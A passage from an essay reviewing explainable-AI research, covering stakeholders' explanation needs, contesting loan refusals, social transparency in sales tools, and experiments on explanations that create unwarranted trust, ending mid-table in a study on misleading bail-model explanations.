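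Builders often needed explanations to show other people. At one bank, data scientists and compliance staff wrote a document early on that justified every feature in the planned model. Many interviewees said that persuading colleagues to trust a model often came before understanding it themselves. A data scientist in finance recalled that once his company's auditors and lawyers trusted his work, his team faced fewer limits on the models it could use and less demanding monitoring. Auditors therefore have good reason to be wary of explanations that builders have chosen.

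Seventeen of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine learning engineers, and none took part as a decision subject, a person about whom an AI-assisted decision is made. The study therefore describes customers' needs secondhand. The same data scientist said that when a bank refuses a loan, its sales staff are often more curious about the reason than the customer is, but he probably heard much less from customers than from sales staff.

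### Same role, different knowledge

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) studied 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. The participants all had the same role, but the researchers chose them to differ in how much they knew about birds and AI, from beginners in both to experts in both.

Each interview lasted about an hour. Participants first described how they used the app and filled in a survey based on the XAI question bank. They then looked at three real identifications: a correct one, a mistake an experienced birder might make, and a mistake no person would make. The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they showed mock-ups of explanations, including heatmaps over the photo, similar training photos, lists of features such as a long beak, and pairs of matching body parts.

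On the survey, participants were curious about nearly everything. But when the researchers asked what they would do to find out, many said they would not go far out of their way, and one preferred not to "ruin the mystique". Those willing to make an effort were mostly AI experts or people with an unusually strong interest in birds. One of these enthusiasts was fairly new to birding, so interest mattered separately from knowledge. This person wanted to know how the app handled difficult birds but said they would never have thought to ask why it gave a particular answer.

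Knowledge made less difference to what participants wanted while using the app. They all wanted practical information, such as when to rely on an identification or how to take a photo the app could identify. Before seeing any mock-ups, eight asked for some sign of the app's confidence. After seeing them, 14 said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves, and seven to decide when to trust the app. Some of the AI experts also wanted to send feedback to the developers, which designers might have expected only from a tester.

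Kim and colleagues' study shows that users want very different amounts of detail. Ehsan and colleagues' experiment also found that people with and without a background in AI perceived explanations differently. However, Kim and colleagues had at most three participants for any combination of bird and AI knowledge, so they could not estimate how much these groups differed. Their participants were also describing how they would use explanations that did not yet exist, in a hobby where mistakes do little harm.

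### Knowledge, goals and interests

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to sorting people by job title because it mixes up what they know with what they want. A doctor and a patient may both count as "consumers" of a diagnosis, though they need different explanations. The researchers also find a single novice-to-expert scale inadequate, because people can be expert in one thing and ignorant of another.

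Suresh and colleagues propose describing what a person knows by its type and by its subject. Knowledge can be formal (learned from textbooks), instrumental (how to use the tools) or personal (lived experience and values). Each type can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. A loan applicant who knows no statistics may still know a great deal about being poor in a particular neighborhood. Suresh and colleagues would consider an explanation of a lending model incomplete if it mentioned skewed data but left out how the data became skewed, for example through redlining. Redlining is the practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighborhoods, often because of race.

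Someone may want an explanation to help them improve a model, check that it complies with rules, decide what to do with its output, justify that decision, find out how it uses their data, learn about the subject, or contest a decision. People in different roles can share any of these goals, and a person's goal can change while their role stays the same. Liao and Varshney give the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk model when she starts using it, and later wants the reasons for one patient's score.

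Suresh and colleagues found that their vocabulary could describe the people in all 58 papers they tested it on. This shows that the categories cover the literature, but not that a designer who knows where someone fits in the scheme can predict which explanation will help them. The scheme also has nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives, so a team could spend a long time filling it in before talking to anyone.

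In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and Speith (2021) judge explanations by whether they satisfy people's "desiderata", meaning their interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands. According to *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), they still group people by role, as users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators, but these roles include people who never use the system.

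Langer and colleagues also separate two sides of each desideratum, which *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper on the construction industry, calls "epistemic" and "substantial". An applicant wants the bank's model to be fair (the substantial side) and wants to be able to tell whether it is (the epistemic side). An explanation can help her judge the model's fairness without making the model any fairer.

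### One refused loan

The following example is invented. A bank scores applicants with a very simple model:

$$\text{score} = \text{income in thousands of dollars} - 5 \times \text{late payments}$$

A bank approves anyone who scores 25 or more. An applicant earns $30,000 and her record lists two late payments, so she scores 20 and the bank refuses her. One of the late payments is someone else's and was added to her record through a clerical error.

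| Person | What they might want to know | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Is the model wrong about applicants like this one? | Error rates for similar applicants; the features that drive its mistakes |
| Loan officer | Can I rely on this score, and what do I tell the customer? | The model's known limits; the reasons for this refusal |
| Auditor | Does the bank's lending follow the rules? | Documentation of the data and features; results for different groups |
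| Applicant | Is this decision right, and what can I do about it? | The record the bank used; the reasons; a way to request a review |

The table is a reasonable first guess, but each row is heavily simplified. According to Hong and colleagues, bank representatives have a strong interest in granting loans and want explanations that suggest how to turn a refusal into an approval. So the loan officer may want much the same information as the applicant. If the refusal stands, she needs a different kind of explanation, one that justifies the decision to the applicant.

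The applicant may be the only person who can spot the late payment recorded in error. If she does, she is doing some of the developer's work. Suresh and colleagues point out that people close to a problem are often better placed than developers to notice errors. They also note that the same information can serve different goals. Evidence that a prediction is unreliable could make a loan officer hesitate and could also support the applicant's complaint.

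A person's role predicts fairly well what they have the power to do. At a bank that uses a model to assess loans, the developer can change the model, the loan officer may be able to override it, the auditor can demand confidential records, and the applicant can only make requests. These differences matter when the bank decides who should receive which information, but it still has to find out what each person wants to do with that information.

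### Grounds for contesting a decision

Two people who are refused a loan can want different things. One accepts the decision and wants to know how to get a loan next year, which researchers call recourse. The other thinks the bank made a mistake and wants to contest the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) likewise distinguishes people seeking recourse, who see the decision as correct, from people contesting it, who see it as incorrect. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information that helps them demand the reversal of a decision about them. Contestability therefore concerns a decision already made, whereas recourse concerns the next one.

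The difference matters for the applicant in the example. Suppose the bank gives her the counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan if her income were $5,000 higher. This is true, because the extra income would have raised her score to 25, but so would correcting the clerical error. If she acts on the explanation, she will try to earn another $5,000 to get a loan she already qualifies for. To contest the refusal, she needs to see the record the bank used, which would be more useful to her than any explanation of the model's reasoning.

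A good explanation is not enough to let people contest a decision. According to *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), people must also know that a decision has been made and that they can contest it, they must have access to a review, and somebody has to carry out the review. The paper drew on submissions from organizations including Microsoft. The submissions treated explanations as necessary for contesting a decision but gave little detail about what the explanations should contain.

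An applicant might also object to the bank using such a model at all. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that to contest a decision, people need explanations of why the organization developed and deployed the system, as well as of the outcome. It is a vision paper, so it does not test whether people want such explanations.

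*Information That Matters*, the study that extended the question bank to people who know little about AI, provides some evidence that explanation needs differ between roles. It involved 24 people, 12 for each of two systems. One system was meant to score Austrian job-seekers' chances of finding work, but privacy objections halted the project before anyone used it. The other was a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls. Each group included decision subjects and experts, such as employment counselors and care workers. Participants questioned a researcher for half an hour and then voted on whether to adopt the system.

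Participants who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it operated. Participants also asked who was responsible for the system, how someone could misuse it, and whether it was right to use it at all. The researchers had no factual answer to the last question because it called for a personal judgment.

The votes suggest that the system mattered more than the role:

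| System | Experts in favor | Decision subjects in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Employment score | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Wristband | 2 of 3 | 9 of 9 |

The numbers are tiny, one of the counselors has no recorded vote, and a vote is only a rough guide to what someone wanted to know. Job-seekers never judged the wristband, so the study compared different people as well as different systems. Participants asked their questions as voters, and none had just lost support because of a score. People in that position might care much less about the designers' intentions than about getting the decision changed.

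### People outside the decision

Secondary stakeholders are people who affect an AI system, or are affected by it, without having a direct relationship with it. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They included developers because developers influence AI broadly. The refused applicant would be a primary stakeholder, because the bank's system affects her directly. A former customer whose repayment history helped train the model fits the secondary category better.

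Ajmani and colleagues describe three conditions for taking part in AI meaningfully, each of which depends on the one before. People need enough information to decide whether to take part, the freedom to agree or refuse, and some ability to shape the result. The former customer may not meet even the first condition if the bank never told her how it used her records. She needs to know that the bank used her data and for what purpose. An explanation of the model's output would not help her much, since she has received no decision.

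An explanation also can't give her the choice to refuse. The people the researchers interviewed fell into three types: reluctant contributors of data, activists without enough support, and well-meaning practitioners who struggled to get consent from so many people. Participants often belonged to more than one group, and one had become an activist after a frustrating time as a data worker. The study recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists and moderator forums, so it probably attracted people who already had complaints. It is better evidence of what those complaints are than of how many people share them.

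### When one person's explanation costs another

An applicant who wants details may clash with a bank that wants to keep its model secret. Three of the organizations in Bhatt and colleagues' study raised privacy concerns because explanations can reveal information about a model or its training data. The IBM designers had mentioned similar worries.

The invented scoring rule shows how such a leak might happen. Suppose the bank tells refused applicants what income would have been enough. An applicant with two late payments is told $35,000, and another with one late payment is told $30,000. If they compare letters and guess that the rule is linear, they can infer that each late payment raises the required income by $5,000. Reconstructing a realistic model would take far more letters, but a competitor could submit many applications.

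Loan officers and risk analysts may disagree about the same explanation too. An officer who learns that slightly more income would get an applicant approved might remind her to declare a second job. But the officer might also encourage the applicant to exaggerate her income, which would worry a risk analyst.

A bank's wish to keep its lending model secret is a poor reason to withhold everything from applicants. An applicant whose record wrongly shows a late payment needs to see that record, which reveals little about how the model weighs it. Someone who suspects that the model's rule is unfair needs much more, including results for other applicants, whose privacy the bank must also protect. An independent auditor could examine the model and those results in confidence, but the applicant would have to trust the auditor's conclusions.

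## Showing users how colleagues handled the AI's advice

A loan officer who doubts a model's score may want to know what her colleagues did when they got a similar one, and why. In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) proposed that AI tools show this information, which they called social transparency, alongside explanations of the model. They were applying Critical Technical Practice because they believed XAI researchers had neglected the organizations in which people use AI.

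HCI researchers had studied the general idea for years. Erickson and Kellogg proposed "social translucence", in which software shows signs of other people's presence and activity so that users can follow familiar social rules online. Gutwin and Greenberg worked out what members of a distributed team need to know about each other's past work, including who did what, when, where and how. Ehsan and colleagues took the term "social transparency" from a 2012 framework by Stuart and colleagues, which describes what people, including onlookers, infer when they can see who others are, what they share and how they interact.

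Whereas Stuart and colleagues were describing features that online tools already had, Ehsan and colleagues had to come up with new ones, so they held four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies. Participants started from written scenarios in cybersecurity, hiring, healthcare and sales, in which a user receives an AI recommendation and wonders whether to accept it. They sketched possible screens and discussed what they would want to know about the system's other users. Their ideas converged on the "4W": who did what with the AI's output, when and why. The "why" is the main addition to Gutwin and Greenberg's list, and participants wanted it as free text to capture the nuances of a decision.

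### The sales scenario

The researchers then drew up a mock-up of a pricing tool and interviewed 29 people from six companies. Fewer than a third were sellers. Most of the others worked in cybersecurity or healthcare, as designers, data scientists or security analysts. Each participant played a salesperson who had to quote a client a price for access-management software. Pilot participants had found the full screen cluttered, so the interviewer revealed it in stages:

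1. The AI recommended a price of $100 and listed the features behind it, such as the product's cost and the seller's quota. The participant named a price and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10.
2. A summary gave the number of teammates who had received the recommendation before and the number who had sold at that price.
3. Three colleagues' records appeared one after another. Each gave the colleague's name, photo and job title, whether they had accepted the AI's price, whether the sale had gone through, a comment and the date. One colleague, a director called Jess, had gone below cost to keep a client. One of the comments mentioned the Covid-19 pandemic.

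Participants thought aloud as they read, then gave a final price and confidence rating. Of the 29, 26 lowered their price and 24 became more confident.

| | Before the colleagues' information | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Standard deviation of prices | $57.20 | $15.80 |
| Mean confidence, out of 10 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

They also ranked the four elements by how much each mattered to their decision:

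| Element | What the screen showed | Mean rank (1 is most important) | What participants used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | The colleague's action and its outcome; the summary | 1.90 | Judging how well the AI performs; deciding whether to read on |
| Why | The comment | 1.97 | Learning facts the model lacks; finding grounds to disagree with it |
| Who | Name, job title and photo | 3.03 | Deciding whose judgment to trust; finding someone to ask |
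| When | The date | 3.10 | Judging whether the reason still applies |

The difference between "what" and "why" is too small to be meaningful with 29 participants, but both ranked well above "who" and "when". The order stayed the same when participants thought about their own work. Designers should still include the date, because a reader needs it to interpret a discount that a colleague gave during the pandemic.

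### What participants thought they gained

Ehsan and colleagues sorted participants' reactions into three levels of context. The technological level covers the AI's past outputs and what people did with them. Several participants said these records gave them a more realistic idea of the AI's performance. Others described "transitive trust", meaning they would trust an AI because colleagues they trusted used it. This requires only a colleague's good reputation, not a look at the AI's results, so it could help new users adopt a good system quickly but could also speed the adoption of a bad one.

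Three records are also too few to judge an AI's performance. Suppose its recommended price is right nine times out of ten. The chance that at least one of three randomly chosen records shows a mistake is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%, and a user who sees one mistake might think the AI is wrong a third of the time. The summary helps if it covers all past recommendations. Voluntary comments may not be representative. The sellers at SalesCorp recorded only borderline recommendations in their shared spreadsheet. Those entries could help with the next borderline case but might make the tool look less reliable than it is.

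At the decision-making level, participants valued what they called "crew knowledge", the informal know-how a team builds up through experience. For example, a colleague may know that an internal project is squeezing a client's budget, which the model's data doesn't show. One seller understood from a colleague's comment why a client had previously paid less than the recommended price, but he noted that the client was now growing and proposed moving closer to the more profitable price. He used the comment without copying the colleague's decision, which is what designers of such tools should hope for.

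Participants also said that colleagues' records would make it easier to contest the AI. A security analyst said that if even one other person had done something similar, "you are safe", because they would share the risk. This would help an employee who has good reason to reject a recommendation but fears the blame, like the analysts at SecureCorp after the company fired Julie. It would equally protect someone who rejects a good recommendation, because the analyst meant safety from blame, whether or not the decision was right.

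The organizational level covers the company's norms and values and who knows what. Participants inferred from Jess's discount that the company valued client relationships and that they might be allowed to offer a discount too. The second inference is risky because a director may have authority that a new seller lacks. One seller wanted to contact Jeff, the colleague with the most recent sale, to find out what was going on. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that such contacts could develop into a "transactive memory system", in which group members keep track of who knows what instead of each learning everything. Participants also expected the records to help with audits. These effects would take months to appear, so an interview of about an hour could only collect people's predictions.

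### Why the lower prices don't show better decisions

The study had no control group. Each participant set a price twice, and some might have changed their minds simply because they had more time to think. The scenario also had no correct price. Ehsan and colleagues write that the information helped participants set prices "more cautiously", but setting a low price only reduces the risk of losing the sale, and it can mean making too little profit.

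The researchers wrote the colleagues' comments, drawing on the workshops, and at least one described a steep discount. If the three colleagues had reported easy sales at $130, participants would probably have raised their prices and might have felt just as confident. Participants' prices also ended up much closer together, with the standard deviation falling by almost three-quarters. Participants may have learned the same relevant facts or copied the same examples, and the study can't show which.

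The study is good evidence that people can make sense of the 4W and see uses for it in their work. Ehsan and colleagues did not design it to measure effects, however, and they call its findings "formative instead of evaluative". To find out whether the 4W improves decisions, researchers would need to show the records to some users and not others, on tasks with known answers. Security alerts would suit this better than prices, because investigators can often find out later whether an alert was real, but nobody knows what a client would have paid. Some records should come from colleagues who were wrong, to test whether users can tell.

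### Experiments on other people's opinions

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three preregistered experiments that come fairly close to showing users how colleagues handled the AI's advice. In the first, 428 online workers judged whether each of 20 movie reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's answers, 15 of which were right. Three of the four groups also saw the answer of another worker, who had judged the review without seeing the AI's answer. In those three groups, the peers agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% and 30% of reviews.

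The researchers measured over-reliance, which is how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, and under-reliance, which is how often they rejected it when it was right. Whichever peers people saw, over-reliance fell, under-reliance rose, and accuracy did not change significantly. Since the AI was right three-quarters of the time,

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.75\,(1 - u) + 0.25\,(1 - o)$$

where $u$ is under-reliance and $o$ is over-reliance. Each percentage point of extra under-reliance therefore cancels out a three-point fall in over-reliance. When an AI is usually right, making people more skeptical of everything it recommends does little good.

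Further analysis suggested that participants could not tell good objections from bad ones. When a peer disagreed with the AI, participants became less likely to follow the AI, whether or not it was right. The peers with the lowest agreement rate disagreed with the AI on 14 reviews on average, but it was wrong on only five, so at least nine of their objections must have been mistaken. Experienced colleagues would presumably object more selectively. But even the peers with the highest agreement rate did not make participants more accurate.

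Peers' answers had one clearer benefit. People's confidence in their correct answers rose when they saw the peers who disagreed most often, with no significant rise in confidence in their wrong ones. This is more informative than the rise in confidence in the sales scenario, because nobody could say which prices were right there.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model. The stated source made no significant difference to how much people relied on the main AI. This suggests that the disagreement mattered more than whether it came from a person, although a named teammate might have more influence than an anonymous online worker. Two of the four groups that saw second opinions were less accurate than the group that saw none.

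The third experiment, with 336 people, let participants decide when to see a peer's answer. On average, the option still reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. But among people who asked for at least one answer, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance when the peers mostly agreed with the AI. This result is promising but less certain, because it depends on comparing people who chose to ask with similar people who never had the option.

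Unlike a 4W record, the peers' answers had no comment, date or outcome, and the peers had not been responding to the AI. A seller who reads that a colleague rejected the AI's price because of a client's frozen budget can check whether her own client has the same problem. Lu and colleagues' participants saw only a peer's "negative" next to the AI's "positive". Reasons might help people separate good objections from bad ones, but these experiments did not test that.

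An older study, *The Perverse Effects of Social Transparency on Online Advice Taking* (Nguyen, Dabbish and Kiesler, 2015), gives some cause for doubt. Participants who saw the web history behind a financial adviser's mediocre advice were more likely to follow it, and they earned less. The effect was stronger when the history suggested that the adviser had concentrated on the task. The adviser was not an AI, but a colleague's long, thoughtful comment could make a poor decision persuasive in the same way.

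People may also follow colleagues to avoid regret. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm. The employee notices that colleagues, or a manager, usually consult either an AI tool or a senior analyst. The employee then does the same or the opposite, and the client dislikes the result. Participants reported more regret when the employee had gone against the norm, and it made no significant difference whether colleagues or the manager had set it. This fits the security analyst's remark about being safe. But participants did not choose what the employee did, so the experiment can't show what they would have decided themselves.

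### Risks and remedies

Participants in the sales study worried about who would see their records and what those people might do with them. The analyst who thought the records would be "extremely important" for audits also warned that some employers would use them for surveillance. Most salespeople welcomed full visibility, while many participants from healthcare and government services were concerned about it. One participant suggested letting each team set its own rules. This is better than one rule for the whole company, but a junior employee may find it hard to object to her team's rules.

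Participants also suggested replacing names with job titles or showing only totals. Either would protect privacy, but the seller who wanted to contact Jeff would no longer know whom to call. Totals also leave out colleagues' reasons, so users who see only that eight of ten colleagues rejected a price feel pressure to follow the majority without being able to check its reasoning.

Several participants worried about groupthink and about people copying a senior colleague or a friend. One thought this would be especially harmful in hiring. Copying also makes the records less informative, because ten matching decisions may reflect one person's judgment if each user follows the one before. Explanations from the AI can add to the pressure. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants making moral decisions conformed about as much to an AI that gave reasons as to a human majority. A tool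 could ask users to record their own decision before showing them anyone else's, much as the interviewers asked for a first price. It could also show how each colleague's decision turned out, so that users don't mistake a popular choice for a successful one.

Users can easily read three comments, but not a list as long as SalesCorp's. Ehsan and colleagues suggest summaries, filters, and letting users define which past cases count as similar. Showing records only on request would reduce clutter, and Lu and colleagues' third experiment gives some support for this approach. Old records need a warning if the model has since changed, because colleagues may have been reacting to mistakes it no longer makes. Ehsan and colleagues also suggest keeping colleagues' records visibly separate from the explanation of the model, so that users know which they are trusting.

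Writing comments takes time, and most of the benefit goes to other people. A designer who had worked with oncologists said they were so short of time that getting feedback from them was very hard. Software can automatically log who did what and when, but not why, which readers need to know to judge whether a past decision applies to their own case.

A company might try to make up for the lack of contributions by extracting knowledge from employees' documents and activity. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues (2024) analyze similar workplace systems, such as those that identify who in a company knows about a subject. They warn that the systems' mistakes can change how employees see each other and themselves, and that the systems may expose people's work without their consent or the necessary context. Their analysis is conceptual, based on a literature review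 and their own experience at a large technology company, so it doesn't establish how often these harms occur, but it does show how this remedy could make the privacy problem worse.

### Explanations for people without colleagues to ask

The 4W was designed for employees. A refused loan applicant has no colleagues' records to consult, but she may still want to know how the system treated other people. *In AI We Trust?* (2019), an earlier scenario study, used "social transparency" to mean information about decisions made for others. It had significant but small effects on all four aspects of trust the study measured. One participant objected that without this information, a judge could not tell whether a recommendation about a defendant was consistent with those about other defendants. Consistent recommendations are useful evidence of equal treatment, but they can all be wrong.

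In *Social Explainability of AI*, Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues wrote and tested "social explanations", which describe the rules and oversight behind an AI system. Their reasoning was that most people board planes without understanding how planes work, because they trust the institutions that oversee aviation. Despite the similar name, social explanations don't cover what colleagues did with the system's output. They need no contributions from other users, but they can't help anyone decide whether a particular output is right.

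The researchers first discussed with 24 people what they wanted to know about AI, then showed online advertisements to 350 people in the UK. The technical explanation gave percentages for factors such as search history and time of day. One social explanation said that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had certified the AI. Another said that the user's data would be deleted after 24 hours, and a third said that the company valued privacy and would not pass data on. Some social explanations, which the researchers called "combined", also mentioned an earlier search by the user. Participants rated their confidence in the system and how much they liked using it for decisions.

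Participants who rated their own digital skills lowest trusted the system least when they got the technical explanation, while those who rated their skills highest trusted it most. Participants trusted the system more with combined explanations than with purely social ones. The differences were small, and average trust was only 2.32 on a scale from 0 to 5. The technical explanations were longer, which may have put some people off.

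The advertisements were not tailored to the participants, so the explanations did not describe how the system had really chosen the ads, and people's trust could not have depended on whether the explanations were true. Kroeger and colleagues acknowledge that winning trust does not make a system trustworthy. This is a particular problem for certificates, because anyone can write that a regulator has approved a product. A useful explanation that cites a certificate would include the certifier's name, what it checked and when, and a link to its findings. The scope of the check also matters, because the refused applicant could learn something from a data protection certificate about how the bank handles her records, but not whether its model had scored her correctly.

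## Experiments on explanations that create unwarranted trust

A company that falsely claims a regulator has certified its AI system is deceiving people on purpose, but designers can also mislead people by accident. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) introduced the term "explainability pitfalls" for the unintended harmful effects of explanations. For example, users may trust a system too much, misjudge what it can do, or rely too heavily on one form of explanation. Pitfalls differ from dark patterns, which are designs that deliberately manipulate users.

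A pitfall and a dark pattern can look identical on the screen. Suppose a lender prints figures beside each decision because its engineers like figures, and customers stop questioning refusals as a result. The display is a pitfall, but it becomes a dark pattern if the lender notices the effect and keeps the figures for that reason. Ehsan and Riedl add that good intentions don't excuse designers from looking for pitfalls.

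Gilpin and colleagues use "dark pattern" more loosely, for systems that gain unwarranted trust through "incomplete, inaccurate or nefarious means". But an incomplete explanation may be an honest mistake, and intent matters when choosing a remedy, because training can help a designer who made a mistake but won't stop a company that profits from misleading users.

Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, describe how such a profit might arise from selling advertising space beside explanations. For example, a rejected job applicant who learns that knowing Python would have got her an interview might see an advertisement for a programming course. They also warn of "spam explanations", which include unnecessary features to attract more valuable advertising. The paper is a proposal with simulations, so it is not evidence that any company does this.

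### Faith in numbers

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) reports the full study behind the concept. The study followed up a hint from the *Frogger* work that people who know computing judge explanations differently. The researchers compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. All participants were adults aged 25 or under, and the two groups had similar levels of education.

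The set-up was much like the 2017 study in which people depended on robots for food. Again, one robot gave reasons, one only announced its moves and one displayed numbers, while all three moved identically. This time the robots had to cross a field of boulders and a river of lava. Participants watched each robot succeed once and fail once, then ranked the robots on five qualities and explained each ranking in writing.

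The numbers were Q-values. A Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the robot's estimate of the reward it can expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. All three robots chose the action with the highest value:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} Q(s,a)$$

The screen didn't show what the numbers measured or which number belonged to which move. Even with labels, the numbers would have shown only that the robot rated one move above another, not how it arrived at the ratings.

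Participants did not prefer numbers in general. Across both groups, the odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times as great for the robot that gave reasons as for the one that announced its moves, and the numerical robot did worse still. The two groups differed more when they compared the numbers with the bare announcements:

| Quality | Which the AI students ranked higher | Which the people without AI training ranked higher |
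|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Announcements | Announcements |
| Friendliness | Announcements | Announcements |
| Confidence in the robot | No clear difference | Announcements |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | No clear difference | Announcements |
| Intelligence | Numbers | No clear difference |

The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements but thought the robot that displayed numbers was more intelligent. Their written answers suggest they associated numbers with mathematics, and mathematics with sound reasoning. One expected the numerical robot to "theoretically succeed more than the others", despite having watched all three succeed and fail with the same moves. Many also thought they could use the numbers later to find faults, even if they couldn't make sense of them yet. Only a few guessed what the numbers meant, although the students had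 taken exams on reinforcement learning, the method the robots used.

Some people without AI training reached a similar belief for the opposite reason, thinking the robot must be intelligent because they could not understand it. Others saw numbers as precise and words as subjective. Unexpectedly, the announcements also reassured this group that the robot's actions matched what was announced. But the software triggered a fixed phrase for each move, so the match proved very little.

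Ehsan and colleagues call both groups' trust in numbers unwarranted, which is only partly fair. Students who inferred that an algorithm was choosing the moves were right, as were the few who worked out that the robot picked the highest number. A developer with labeled Q-values could see when the robot had nearly chosen another move. The students' mistake was to think that this robot was smarter than the one that announced its moves, when both used the same algorithm.

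The most popular robot deserves as much suspicion. Its reasons came from a method that, like the one in the *Frogger* studies, produces plausible explanations. Participants called it relatable and humanlike, and one of its lines was "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!" They had no better reason to be confident in this robot than in the other two. Its friendly sentences may have been a bigger pitfall than the numbers, which *The Who in XAI* treats as the pitfall.

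The study measured stated perceptions. Participants had to rank the robots without ties, so the rankings don't show how much they trusted any of them. Participants also never had to decide whether to follow a robot's advice, so the study did not measure the over-reliance that the researchers warn about. The researchers could not randomly assign people an AI background, so other differences between students and online workers may have contributed to the results.

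### Data scientists and their tools

The AI students were still learning, but professionals make similar mistakes with explanations designed for them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use tools meant to reveal how a model works. Five used SHAP's lists of feature contributions. Six used a generalized additive model, which a person can read directly because it adds up a separate effect for each feature:

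$$\text{score} = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Each participant received a model that predicted whether people in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. The researchers had first interviewed six other data scientists about common problems in their work and built those problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The model's predictions then spiked at age 38.

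| Problem | Participants who identified it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 |
| A few misclassified cases give little guidance on improving a model | 8 |
| Average ages stood in for missing ones | 4 |
| Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours came in arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

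The researchers followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, even with standard tutorials. Participants also leaned toward deploying models they had recognized as suspicious, even when the researchers showed them manipulated, nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists did this less. Some participants trusted the tools because they were publicly available or because they produced charts.

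Kaur and colleagues measured participants' understanding and their stated willingness to deploy a model. Spotting a planted problem is a much better test than ranking a robot's intelligence, because it has a right answer. But every participant used a tool, and the data scientists might have missed even more problems without one, so the study doesn't show that the tools made them careless. It does suggest that labeling the robot's Q-values and adding a tutorial would not be enough to prevent misunderstandings.

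### Explanations without content

Researchers can test whether people respond to an explanation's content by comparing it with an explanation that has almost none. The 1978 experiment on "placebic" information did this at a library copying machine, where a researcher asked people to let her go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. If she said only that she had to make copies, 93% agreed.

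*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with a nutrition app. Thirty people were randomly divided into three groups of ten. Each person used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations, another got placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and the third got explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and the app's certainty.

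| Participants who... | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| agreed that they felt they had understood how it worked | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The most worrying result is that eight people felt they had understood the app's algorithm. The app had told them almost nothing about it, and there was no algorithm, because the researchers had simulated the recommendations.

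The salad result is less clear. The supposedly empty explanation promised that participants would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to the promise, which gave them some information, though no evidence to support it.

This study measured both stated trust and behavior. However, it can't show that people followed bad advice, because participants had to weigh the mother's diet against her tastes, and choosing salad was not a mistake. All 30 participants also had a background in information technology, and the stakes were low.

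Eiband and colleagues recommend that other researchers include a placebic explanation as a baseline. The total effect of an explanation then splits into two parts:

$$\text{real} - \text{none} = (\text{placebic} - \text{none}) + (\text{real} - \text{placebic})$$

The first part is the effect of receiving any explanation, and the second is the effect of its content. In the salad example, the first part accounts for four people and the second for none. Most user studies compare only real explanations with no explanation, so their results can't separate the two effects.

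### Explanations that hide what a model uses

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) set out to mislead people. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use when advising a judge on bail. The students most often chose to exclude race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model that relied on race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

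Next they wrote explanations that imitated the model's decisions with different features. They measured "fidelity", the share of cases in which the explanation and the model give the same output. A simple case from their paper shows why this measure can fail. Suppose features $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same value, and $x_2$ is the prohibited one:

$$\text{model: } x_2 \ge 0 \qquad\qquad \text{explanation: } x_1 \ge 0$$

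The two rules agree every time, so the explanation has 100% fidelity, but it is not faithful because it names a feature the model never uses. Real features are rarely identical, but many are correlated, so an explanation can often reproduce decisions based on race without mentioning race.

Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

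| What the student saw | Agreement with the model's decisions | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
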